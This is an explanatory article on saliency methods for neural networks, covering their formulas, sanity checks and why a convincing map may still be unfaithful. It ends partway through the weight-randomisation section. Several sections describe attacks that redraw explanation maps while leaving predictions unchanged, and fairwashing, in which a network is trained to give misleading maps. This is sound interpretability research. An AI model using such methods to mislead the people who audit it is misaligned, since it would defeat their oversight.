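# Sanity checks for saliency methods, and why explanations need causal as well as correlational validation

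## What saliency methods compute and what it means to validate one

A saliency method, also called an attribution method, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output of a machine learning model, usually a neural network. The parts may be pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence or columns in a table. The scores for one input form a saliency map, which for images is usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a model, and some hope the maps will let a doctor or a judge see what an individual prediction was based on.

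Researchers often chose saliency methods by how good the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that looks can mislead, because some widely used methods gave almost the same map for a trained network as for a network with random weights. A sanity check tests a minimum condition that a method has to meet before anyone relies on it.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Their saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned to use gender. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained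 network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The diagnosis was probably right. But a map that highlighted faces only because they are full of sharp edges would have led to the same fix by luck, and a more balanced training set might have improved accuracy whatever the map had shown.

### Why there is no answer key

Saliency maps are hard to validate because nobody has correct labels to compare them with, as we do for a classifier's outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a method has to return one score for each of an input's *d* features, but only one prediction constrains those scores, so infinitely many sets of scores fit.

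People cannot supply the true saliency map for a network either, because anyone who could would already know how the network arrives at its output and would not need a saliency method. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

A saliency map should show which features the model used, even if they are spurious. When those features are unknown, people can instead draw a box around the object in the photograph and check how much of the map falls inside. But this tests whether the map matches the object's location, and the network may be using something else. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A correct map for that model would highlight the snow, not the animal. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*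 (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, between the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction.

When a saliency map looks odd, the fault may lie in the model or in the saliency method. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method gave high scores to the leaf as well as the insect. The leaf may have helped the network recognise the butterfly, or the method may have scored the leaf too highly. They report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the method.

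One way to validate a saliency method is to test it on cases where the correct answer is known by construction. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for instance, generates artificial tables of data in which the true score of every column can be derived mathematically. But it is an assumption that a method's performance on such data carries over to a large network trained on natural data. Validation remains an open problem for ordinary models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers fall back on indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions on different tasks and models.

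### The methods and their formulas

Below, *x* is the input, *S(x)* is the score the network gives the class in question before the last step turns scores into probabilities, and *E(x)* is the saliency map. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry.

**Gradient.** The gradient is the oldest of these methods and the basis of most of the others:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

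In a gradient saliency map, a pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. For colour images, they took the largest absolute value of the gradient over the three colour channels, which discards the sign.

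**Gradient times input.** Multiplying by the input gives

$$E_{\text{g×i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

so that a feature needs both a steep effect and a large value of its own to score high.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues saw a flaw in the plain gradient. Take a network with one input that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Its output climbs from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output of 1. Their remedy needs a reference input *x′*, which stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say), and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the actual input:

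$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method thus gives each feature its share of the change in the score along the whole path, including steep stretches before the function goes flat. In the example, with the reference at 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the integral, ½, by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1. The scores always add up to *S(x)* − *S(x′)*, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

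**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the maps of *N* copies of the input, each with fresh random noise *gᵢ* from a normal distribution:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i)$$

Scores that depend on the exact pixel values tend to cancel out, and scores that hold across the neighbourhood remain. *E* can be the gradient or any other method.

**Guided Backpropagation.** A computer finds a gradient by passing a signal backwards from the output through one layer after another. Many layers end in ReLUs, units that let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, and ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second block, for signals that are themselves negative. If *f* is the value that entered the ReLU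 and *R* the signal arriving from above, the signal that continues downwards is

$$R_{\text{down}} = \mathbf{1}[f > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

where each **1** equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. The idea is to keep only the routes by which a feature raises the output. The pictures are strikingly sharp. They are also no longer gradients of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out, and Mucsányi and colleagues see no justification for why the rule should work as an explanation.

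**Grad-CAM.** Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, a feature map *Aᵏ*. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over the *Z* cells of each feature map, and use the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

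A region gets a high value if it strongly activates the filters that raise the class score. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks used for most of the experiments.

**Guided Grad-CAM.** To regain the detail, they enlarge that grid to the size of the image and multiply it by the Guided Backpropagation map:

$$E_{\text{GGC}} = \text{enlarged}(E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}) \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

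Grad-CAM picks out the region of the cat, and Guided Backpropagation fills in its stripes and ears.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP starts from the class score and hands it back layer by layer, by fixed rules, until all of it lies on the input features. There are several rules. For the common one called ε-LRP, in a ReLU network without additive bias terms, the outcome is close to something already on this list:

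$$E_{\text{LRP}}(x) \propto x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

This equivalence holds up to a scaling factor and a small term that keeps the division stable. Under those conditions, LRP and gradient times input are nearly the same method, so agreement between their maps does not independently confirm either one.

### A linear model by hand

Take a model with two inputs, *S(x)* = 3*x₁* − 2*x₂*, and the input *x* = (1, 4). The score is 3 − 8 = −5.

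The gradient is the weight vector, *w* = (3, −2). Gradient times input is (1 × 3, 4 × −2) = (3, −8). For Integrated Gradients, the gradient is the same at every point on the path, so the formula reduces to (*x* − *x′*) ⊙ *w*. With the reference *x′* at (0, 0), this gives (3, −8), the same as gradient times input. With the reference at (1, 1), it gives (0, −6).

| Method | Score for *x₁* | Score for *x₂* | Sum |
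|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −8 | −5 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | 3 | −8 | −5 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (1, 1) | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Completeness provides a check on the arithmetic. The model's score at (1, 1) is 1, and −5 − 1 = −6, as it should be. (The linear example in Adebayo and colleagues has an extra factor of one half in the Integrated Gradients result. It comes from a stray α inside the integral, and with it the scores would add up to only half the change.)

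The maps disagree even though this model is simple enough for anyone to understand completely. By magnitude, the gradient ranks *x₁* first and the other methods rank *x₂* first. Moving the reference point in Integrated Gradients can reduce the attribution to *x₁* to zero, although *x₁* has the larger weight. None of these results is a mistake, because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures how the score would respond to a small change in each feature, gradient times input measures how much each feature contributes to the current score, and Integrated Gradients measures that contribution relative to a chosen reference point. "Importance" could mean any of these, which is a second reason, besides the opacity of large networks, why there is no single true map.

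Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow the choice with axioms, properties that any good method should have, such as completeness. But more than one method can satisfy a reasonable list of axioms. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature. The Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the features could be added, gives each feature one half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that such axioms are often too restrictive. They instead define scores for the simplest possible functions and use these to build scores for more complex ones. Different choices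 of the initial scores lead to different known methods.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst combination when the stakes are high. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

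Their argument implies that better performance by users in a study does not establish that an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look meaningful, and would make better decisions with the explanations than without them, even though the highlights are random by design. Approval by human judges does not establish faithfulness either, because the judges cannot see inside the model any better than the people who built the method.

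In the Grad-CAM study, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. This is good evidence that people can identify the class from a Guided Grad-CAM map, but weak evidence about the network. Guided Grad-CAM later failed the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues.

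*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how, on the language benchmark ERASER, methods that score well on computational measures often miss the words that human annotators marked as evidence. The methods aren't necessarily wrong, since the model may have used other words. Even a faithful map may not help anyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats whether correct explanations lead to human understanding as a separate question, on which the existing evidence is mixed.

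No saliency map is perfectly faithful, because compressing a large computation into one number per feature always loses some information. A critic who looks hard enough can always find an input where the loss shows. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than as all or nothing.

### The logic of a sanity check

Researchers can show that a saliency method fails even without a known correct explanation to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues observe that every method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. If an invariance conflicts with the intended use, the method is unsuitable for that use.

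An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network, so its output stays the same when the network changes. However well the edges trace the animal, they cannot explain why a network confused a wolf with a husky, because a debugging tool has to give different results for a broken model and a sound one.

A saliency map's invariance to a change in the network can also be desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same map, even if they compute that output differently. Whether the map should change depends on whether the change to the network affects what the user wants explained.

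A saliency method must depend on the model to explain it, but that dependence is not sufficient. For example, a method could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and display the output as a heatmap. The heatmap would change completely whenever the weights changed, but it would not explain how the network makes its predictions.

A saliency map should change notably when the model does, but the map of an untrained network need not be free of all information. Mucsányi and colleagues consider that second requirement too strong, because even an untrained network can carry useful information. With only a final linear layer trained on top of random weights, an image network can reach 4% accuracy on a task with a thousand classes, where guessing would get 0.1%. They call any method that fails the first requirement unusable. Adebayo and colleagues are more careful, and allow that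 a map which ignores the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, for the few tasks where that is enough. Their reading is better, because the argument only shows that a method is unsuitable for a particular purpose.

Researchers can observe a model by running it on inputs as they come and recording which quantities correlate, or intervene by setting an input, a weight or an internal value and measuring what changes as a result. A well-controlled intervention can distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely tends to occur with it, which observation alone cannot do.

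## Tests that change the input and leave the prediction alone

If changing the input doesn't change a model's prediction, it seems reasonable to expect the saliency map to stay the same too. Researchers can test this by comparing the maps before and after the change. In some tests, they re-encode a whole dataset and adjust the network so that its predictions stay the same. In others, they alter one image by an amount too small for a person to see. Many popular methods fail these tests, although a failure is harder to interpret than it first appears.

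### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built two networks that differ only in how they expect pixel values to be encoded. Each unit in the first layer of a network computes *w·x* + *b*, where *w* holds the unit's weights and the bias *b* is a constant. Now add the same vector *m* to every input in the dataset, and change each first-layer bias to *b* − *w·m*. The two changes cancel:

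$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Every first-layer unit has the same value as before, so all later layers do too, and the two networks give identical outputs on corresponding inputs. If *S₁* and *S₂* are their class scores, then *S₂(u)* = *S₁(u − m)* for any input *u*, where *m* is the shift. The gradient of *S₂* at the shifted image therefore equals the gradient of *S₁* at the original.

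Kindermans and colleagues propose that a saliency method should match the model's sensitivity to a transformation of the input, a requirement they call input invariance. If the transformation does not affect the model's prediction, as here, the saliency map should not change either.

The problem appears even in a single unit with *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = 0. Shifting the input *x* = (1, 0) by *m* = (−1, −1) gives (0, −1), and the new bias is 0 − (−3) = 3.

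| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Output | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, reference at zero | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, reference at the minimum pixel | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Gradient times input gives the first feature all the credit in the original network and none in the shifted one. In the shifted network the scores add up to −1, and the bias contributes the remaining 3 points of the output, which the method assigns to no feature. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem if its reference input is set to the lowest pixel value in the data. That value is 0 before the shift and −1 after it, so the difference between the input and the reference stays at (1, 0).

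Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. One version took pixels between 0 and 1, the other took pixels between −1 and 0, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, as did PatternNet, which passes a signal back through patterns estimated from the data. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both when the reference was the minimum pixel value, but different maps when it was zero. The maps also differed for gradient times input and for LRP, which has an implicit reference of zero. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method it averaged.

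The change is easy to predict on these images. When pixels range from 0 to 1, the black background is zero, so gradient times input gives it a score of zero whatever the gradient. When pixels range from −1 to 0, the white strokes are zero instead, so the nonzero scores move from the digit to the background.

The minimum-pixel reference works only because this shift is the same for every pixel. Suppose instead *m* is (0, 1) in the small example. The input becomes (1, 1), the bias becomes −1, and the output is still 2. The lowest value anywhere in the data is still 0, so the reference stays at (0, 0), and Integrated Gradients now returns (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Kindermans and colleagues produced this effect on MNIST with a checkerboard shift, and the checkerboard showed up in the maps.

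They went on to put a hand-drawn cat into the explanation of a digit. For gradient times input, the map of the shifted network is (*x* + *m*) ⊙ ∂*S₁*/∂*x*. Setting this equal to a picture of a cat, *ŝ*, and solving for the shift gives

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial S_1/\partial x} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. They limited *m* to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either reference. PatternAttribution, a relative of PatternNet, did not show it. That method sets its reference from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output, and adding a constant to the inputs leaves a covariance unchanged.

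### Whether a changed map is a wrong map

A good objection is that re-encoding the pixels changes the meaning of zero from black to white. In a linear model, gradient times input is exactly each feature's contribution relative to an input of zeros. Both maps may therefore be right, since one shows contributions relative to a black image and the other relative to a white one.

The algebra supports the objection for Integrated Gradients. Since *S₂(u)* = *S₁(u − m)*, the shifted network with reference *x′* + *m* gets the same map as the original network with reference *x′*. The method fails only when someone shifts the data but not the reference. Even the cat in the map is defensible, because every shifted image contains a faint cat, and compared with a blank input, those pixels do push the first-layer units up or down before the bias cancels the effect.

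But the cat is in every image, so it cannot explain why the network classified this one as a 3 and another as a 7, which is what most people want from the map. Pixel encoding is also a convention that the person reading the heatmap may know nothing about. Someone who runs gradient times input unintentionally picks black or white as the reference. So the shift test is better evidence of a hidden choice of reference than of an error in the formula. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to remove the shift, but concede that this would not cover every transformation.

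Passing the test is weak evidence that a saliency method explains the model. An edge detector would pass the uniform shift, since a constant change in brightness moves no edges, and a fixed heatmap that does not depend on the model would pass every version. Guided Backpropagation passes because its maps depend only on the weights and on which ReLUs are active, and both are the same in the two networks by construction. Yet its maps look nearly the same when the weights are random.

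### Choosing the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the network's score is close to zero, so that the map can be read as dividing up the whole score. They also want the reference to contain no signal, because an image that scores zero can still contain some. For example, someone could add a tiny, carefully designed perturbation to a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the reference, the explanation for a real elephant would include traces of the microscope. For object recognition, they suggest a black image. Random noise would also qualify, though they expect black to give cleaner pictures.

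For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No real sentence has such embeddings. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so in the limit a completely unimportant word would have a vector of zeros.

Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*, so with a black reference, a pure black pixel gets zero even if the network relies on it heavily, for instance to recognise a black cat. With a white reference, the same happens to white pixels, such as those in snow. Kindermans and colleagues used the image network VGG-16 to compare maps of the same photographs under different references, and found visible differences. The method does not specify which reference to use. A map from Integrated Gradients is hard to interpret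 unless the reference is reported with it.

### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients to satisfy two axioms, each of which rules out a different kind of bad saliency map.

**Sensitivity** requires that if an input and its reference differ in just one feature and the model gives them different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this wherever the function has gone flat, as in the earlier one-feature example. Sundararajan and colleagues add the converse requirement that a feature gets a score of zero if the function does not depend on it, which an edge detector violates.

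Guided Backpropagation also violates sensitivity. Consider the network

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The output is 2 at (3, 0) and 1 at (3, 1), so the second feature affects it. But the backpropagated signal that reaches that feature's ReLU is negative, so Guided Backpropagation discards the signal and gives the feature a score of zero for every input. On an image, evidence that lowered the class score in this way would be missing from the heatmap.

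**Implementation invariance** is the rule from the previous section that networks with identical outputs get identical maps. The network

$$g(x_1,x_2) = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

computes the same function as *f*. When *x₁* is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer brackets are equal, and when it is below 1, both outputs are zero. DeepLIFT, a method that works backwards through the network, nevertheless explains them differently. It compares each unit's value with its value at a reference input, and passes back credit in proportion to these finite changes.

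For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) in *f* and (2, −1) in *g*. In *f*, the expression inside the outer brackets rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves each contribution. In *g*, the inner expression and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the contributions are unchanged. LRP also gives the two networks different maps, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. SmoothGrad and the Shapley-based method SHAP satisfy the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

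This matters because training can end at either set of weights, depending on the random starting point, and a user would then see a different explanation of identical behaviour. Gradients are safe because of the chain rule: the slopes of the intermediate steps combine into the slope of the whole function, however somebody has divided it up. Ratios of finite changes do not combine that way in general. (They do along a single chain of units, where the intermediate terms cancel, although the formula that Sundararajan and colleagues print implies otherwise. The trouble starts where several inputs meet.)

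A method can satisfy implementation invariance and still fail the shift test, as gradient times input does, because the original and shifted networks are different functions, one displaced from the other by *m*. Two networks that compute the same function must have the same gradient, so Kindermans and colleagues are wrong to say that gradients would give different maps for networks with different weights and identical predictions. They are right to say this of Guided Backpropagation. At *x* = 1, it gives a score of −1 for a network that computes −*x* directly and 0 for one that computes max(0, −*x*) − max(0, *x*).

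### Small changes that redraw the map

The shift test changes an entire dataset and the network's biases. Another test changes a single input slightly and leaves the network alone. For example, a model might return the larger of two features, max(*x₁*, *x₂*). At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1 but the gradient is (0, 1), so changing each feature by 0.01 reverses the saliency map.

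Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes in photographs. With *D* as a measure of how different two maps are, they looked for the perturbation *δ* that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(E(x),\,E(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel and the same predicted class}$$

One version of the search changed the input to lower the scores of the pixels that ranked highest at the start, another to move the map's centre of mass, and a third to shift the scores towards a region chosen in advance. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the picture correctly.

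They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and included a control in which every pixel went up or down by *ε* at random. With *ε* = 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, even this random noise left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. The deliberate perturbations changed the saliency maps far more, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust method.

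The figure for random noise overstates the change, because this measure counts a pixel as lost even if its immediate neighbour has taken its place. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The problem also affects methods that do not use gradients. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes a digit classifier whose predicted probabilities barely changed under random noise while its explanations varied considerably. Explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, were the worst affected.

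Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire map. They picked a target map *hᵗ*, usually the explanation of some other photograph, and adjusted the image to minimise

$$\|E(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|S(x_{\text{adv}}) - S(x)\|^2$$

where *S* here covers the outputs for all classes, and *γ* sets how strictly they must stay put. They ran this on 100 images for each of six methods, and obtained maps that closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around a thousandth. In one case the target was an image of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". The six methods included Guided Backpropagation, which passes the shift test, and PatternAttribution, which had resisted even the cat.

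Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically why a saliency map can change when the prediction does not. All the images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient but leaves the score unchanged. They proved that, for a smooth network and a gradient rescaled to length one, the change in the map is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks where the curvature has no limit, as the model max(*x₁*, *x₂*) does wherever its two features are equal.

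This suggests a remedy. One can compute the map on a copy of the network in which a rounded function replaces each ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

A smaller *β* makes the bend gentler. Values around 1 worked well, and lowering *β* recovered the original maps from manipulated images. SmoothGrad has a similar effect, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent for a one-layer network. However, the smoothed map describes the rounded network, not the one that made the prediction. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, since a uniformly grey map would be perfectly stable.

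Ghorbani and colleagues say that fragility does not show that the original maps were wrong. A gradient map measures how the score would respond to tiny changes at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. The two maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two points, as max(*x₁*, *x₂*) does.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a stronger criticism, treating manipulated saliency maps as a case of two incompatible explanations that fit equally well. It argues that if the questions an explanation is meant to answer determined the map, a perturbation that preserved the answers would also preserve the map. This argument holds if the only question is what the network outputs, but not if the question is how the output responds to small changes in the input, because the answers to that question differ between the original and perturbed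 inputs.

A saliency map may describe the gradient accurately and still be no use to the person reading it. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map for an indistinguishable image with the same diagnosis would lead the doctor to biopsy a different spot, the map is unfit for that purpose.

A model's owner can also manipulate saliency maps without changing the images. Natural images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel grids. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen slopes perpendicular to the surface. A developer could therefore train a network to match the original's predictions on real data but produce misleading maps. Gradient methods are vulnerable to this because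 they include the network's response to changes that never occur in real images.

### Attacks and remedies since 2025

The early attacks needed access to the network's internals, so critics could call them impractical. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the predictions and the maps. It finds the class that the network ranks second for an image, takes a picture that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, and blends that picture's highest-scoring pixels faintly into the original. This took a single step and changed the maps much more than Gaussian noise did, for gradients, Integrated Gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT. The effect was larger on a vision transformer than on an older convolutional network. Part of the change may be legitimate, however, because a faithful map might well respond to pieces of a cat mixed into a picture of a dog.

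In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. The models' saliency maps show how similar each patch of an image is to a phrase. The attack makes the patches more similar to a different phrase while keeping the overall prediction steady. No predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. On ImageNet, the overlap between the most highlighted areas before and after the attack fell to between 0.45 and 0.55, where 1 would mean no change. The effect was much weaker on the photo collection Flickr30k, where the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87.

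Ordinary attacks on the prediction did not shift the maps in the same way, even with larger perturbations, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have this effect. The vulnerability may come from the type of map. CLIP's prediction comes from a single summary of the whole image, while the map comes from the separate patches, so an attacker can change the map and leave the summary largely intact. The summary did change somewhat, and for two of the three models on ImageNet its similarity to the original dropped to about 0.81. CLIP dates from 2021, so these results do not cover the newest systems that combine images and text.

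Other recent work tries to repair the model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, gives sparser maps that are more stable under random noise but can still be brittle. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) starts from a broader form of input invariance, in which some transformations should change the map in a predictable way. If the picture moves to the left, the highlighted area should move with it. The paper uses violations of this rule as a training signal, because the network may itself be relying on inconsistent evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* leaves open whether anyone can guarantee a limit on how much a map will change under every small perturbation.

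In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that most fragility tests wrongly attribute weaknesses of the network to the saliency method, because the network may treat images differently even when they look alike to people. In one of their examples, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel led the network to misclassify about half of the altered copies. They instead generate similar-looking images for which the predicted class's score stays within a set distance of the original, and measure how much the saliency map changes. An older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for stability on a network with 83.9% accuracy and fourth on a poorly trained one with 56.9%. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

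A consistent ranking does not prove that the new measure is right. Kiourti and colleagues define it as the plain distance between two sets of scores, so a method that produces smaller scores has an advantage on any network. They also compared stability with faithfulness, which they measured by how well the scores predict the effect of removing pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and more faithful. They ask whether stability trades off against faithfulness. If it does, choosing a method for its stable maps would mean accepting a less accurate account of the model.

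## Replacing the model's weights with random ones

The weight-randomisation test replaces a model's learned weights with random ones and checks that the saliency map changes. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that looks the same when the weights are random can't be used to find out what the network has learned. The shift test, by contrast, keeps the model's predictions the same and checks that the map doesn't change. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight-randomisation test in 2018, and researchers still run it on new saliency methods.

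### The procedure

The test starts with a trained network, an input, and the saliency map for one class. The steps are:

1. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same input and class.
2. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, measure again, and continue until no learned weights remain.

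Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also tried independent randomisation, in which one layer gets random weights while the others keep their trained weights. This helps show which layers a map depends on.

For photographs, they used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomised it in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time, including the biases and the variables that normalise each layer's values. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

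The network stops working long before the last stage. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the accuracy of two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, fell to about 0.1%, chance level for a thousand classes, as soon as one layer was random. Every later stage compares the original map with the map of a network whose accuracy is already at chance.

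### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used four similarity scores. Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. If there are *n* pixels without ties, and *dᵢ* is the difference between pixel *i*'s ranks in the two maps, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The signed version ranks the scores from most negative to most positive, while the absolute version drops the minus signs before ranking.

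The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in two images. For windows *A* and *B* with means *m*, variances *v* and covariance *c*, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2m_Am_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where *k₁* and *k₂* are constants that keep the division stable. The first factor compares the average level, and the second is high when the two patterns rise and fall together by similar amounts.

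The last score uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), an older computer vision technique. It divides each map into cells, records how strong the edges are in each direction within each cell, and correlates the two maps' records. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not the network's gradients.

Adebayo and colleagues compared real saliency maps for 50 photographs with maps of random numbers to find out what scores chance alone produces. For each of three methods, all four average scores were within 0.005 of zero. A score well above zero therefore means that two maps are more similar than chance alone would make them.

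### What happened to each map

| Method | Effect of random weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but SSIM stays high | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Gradient times input | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Depends on the score |
| Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Depends on the score |

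Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset. For example, Adebayo and colleagues used an Inception v4 network that predicted a child's age from a bone X-ray. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from it whether the network had been trained.

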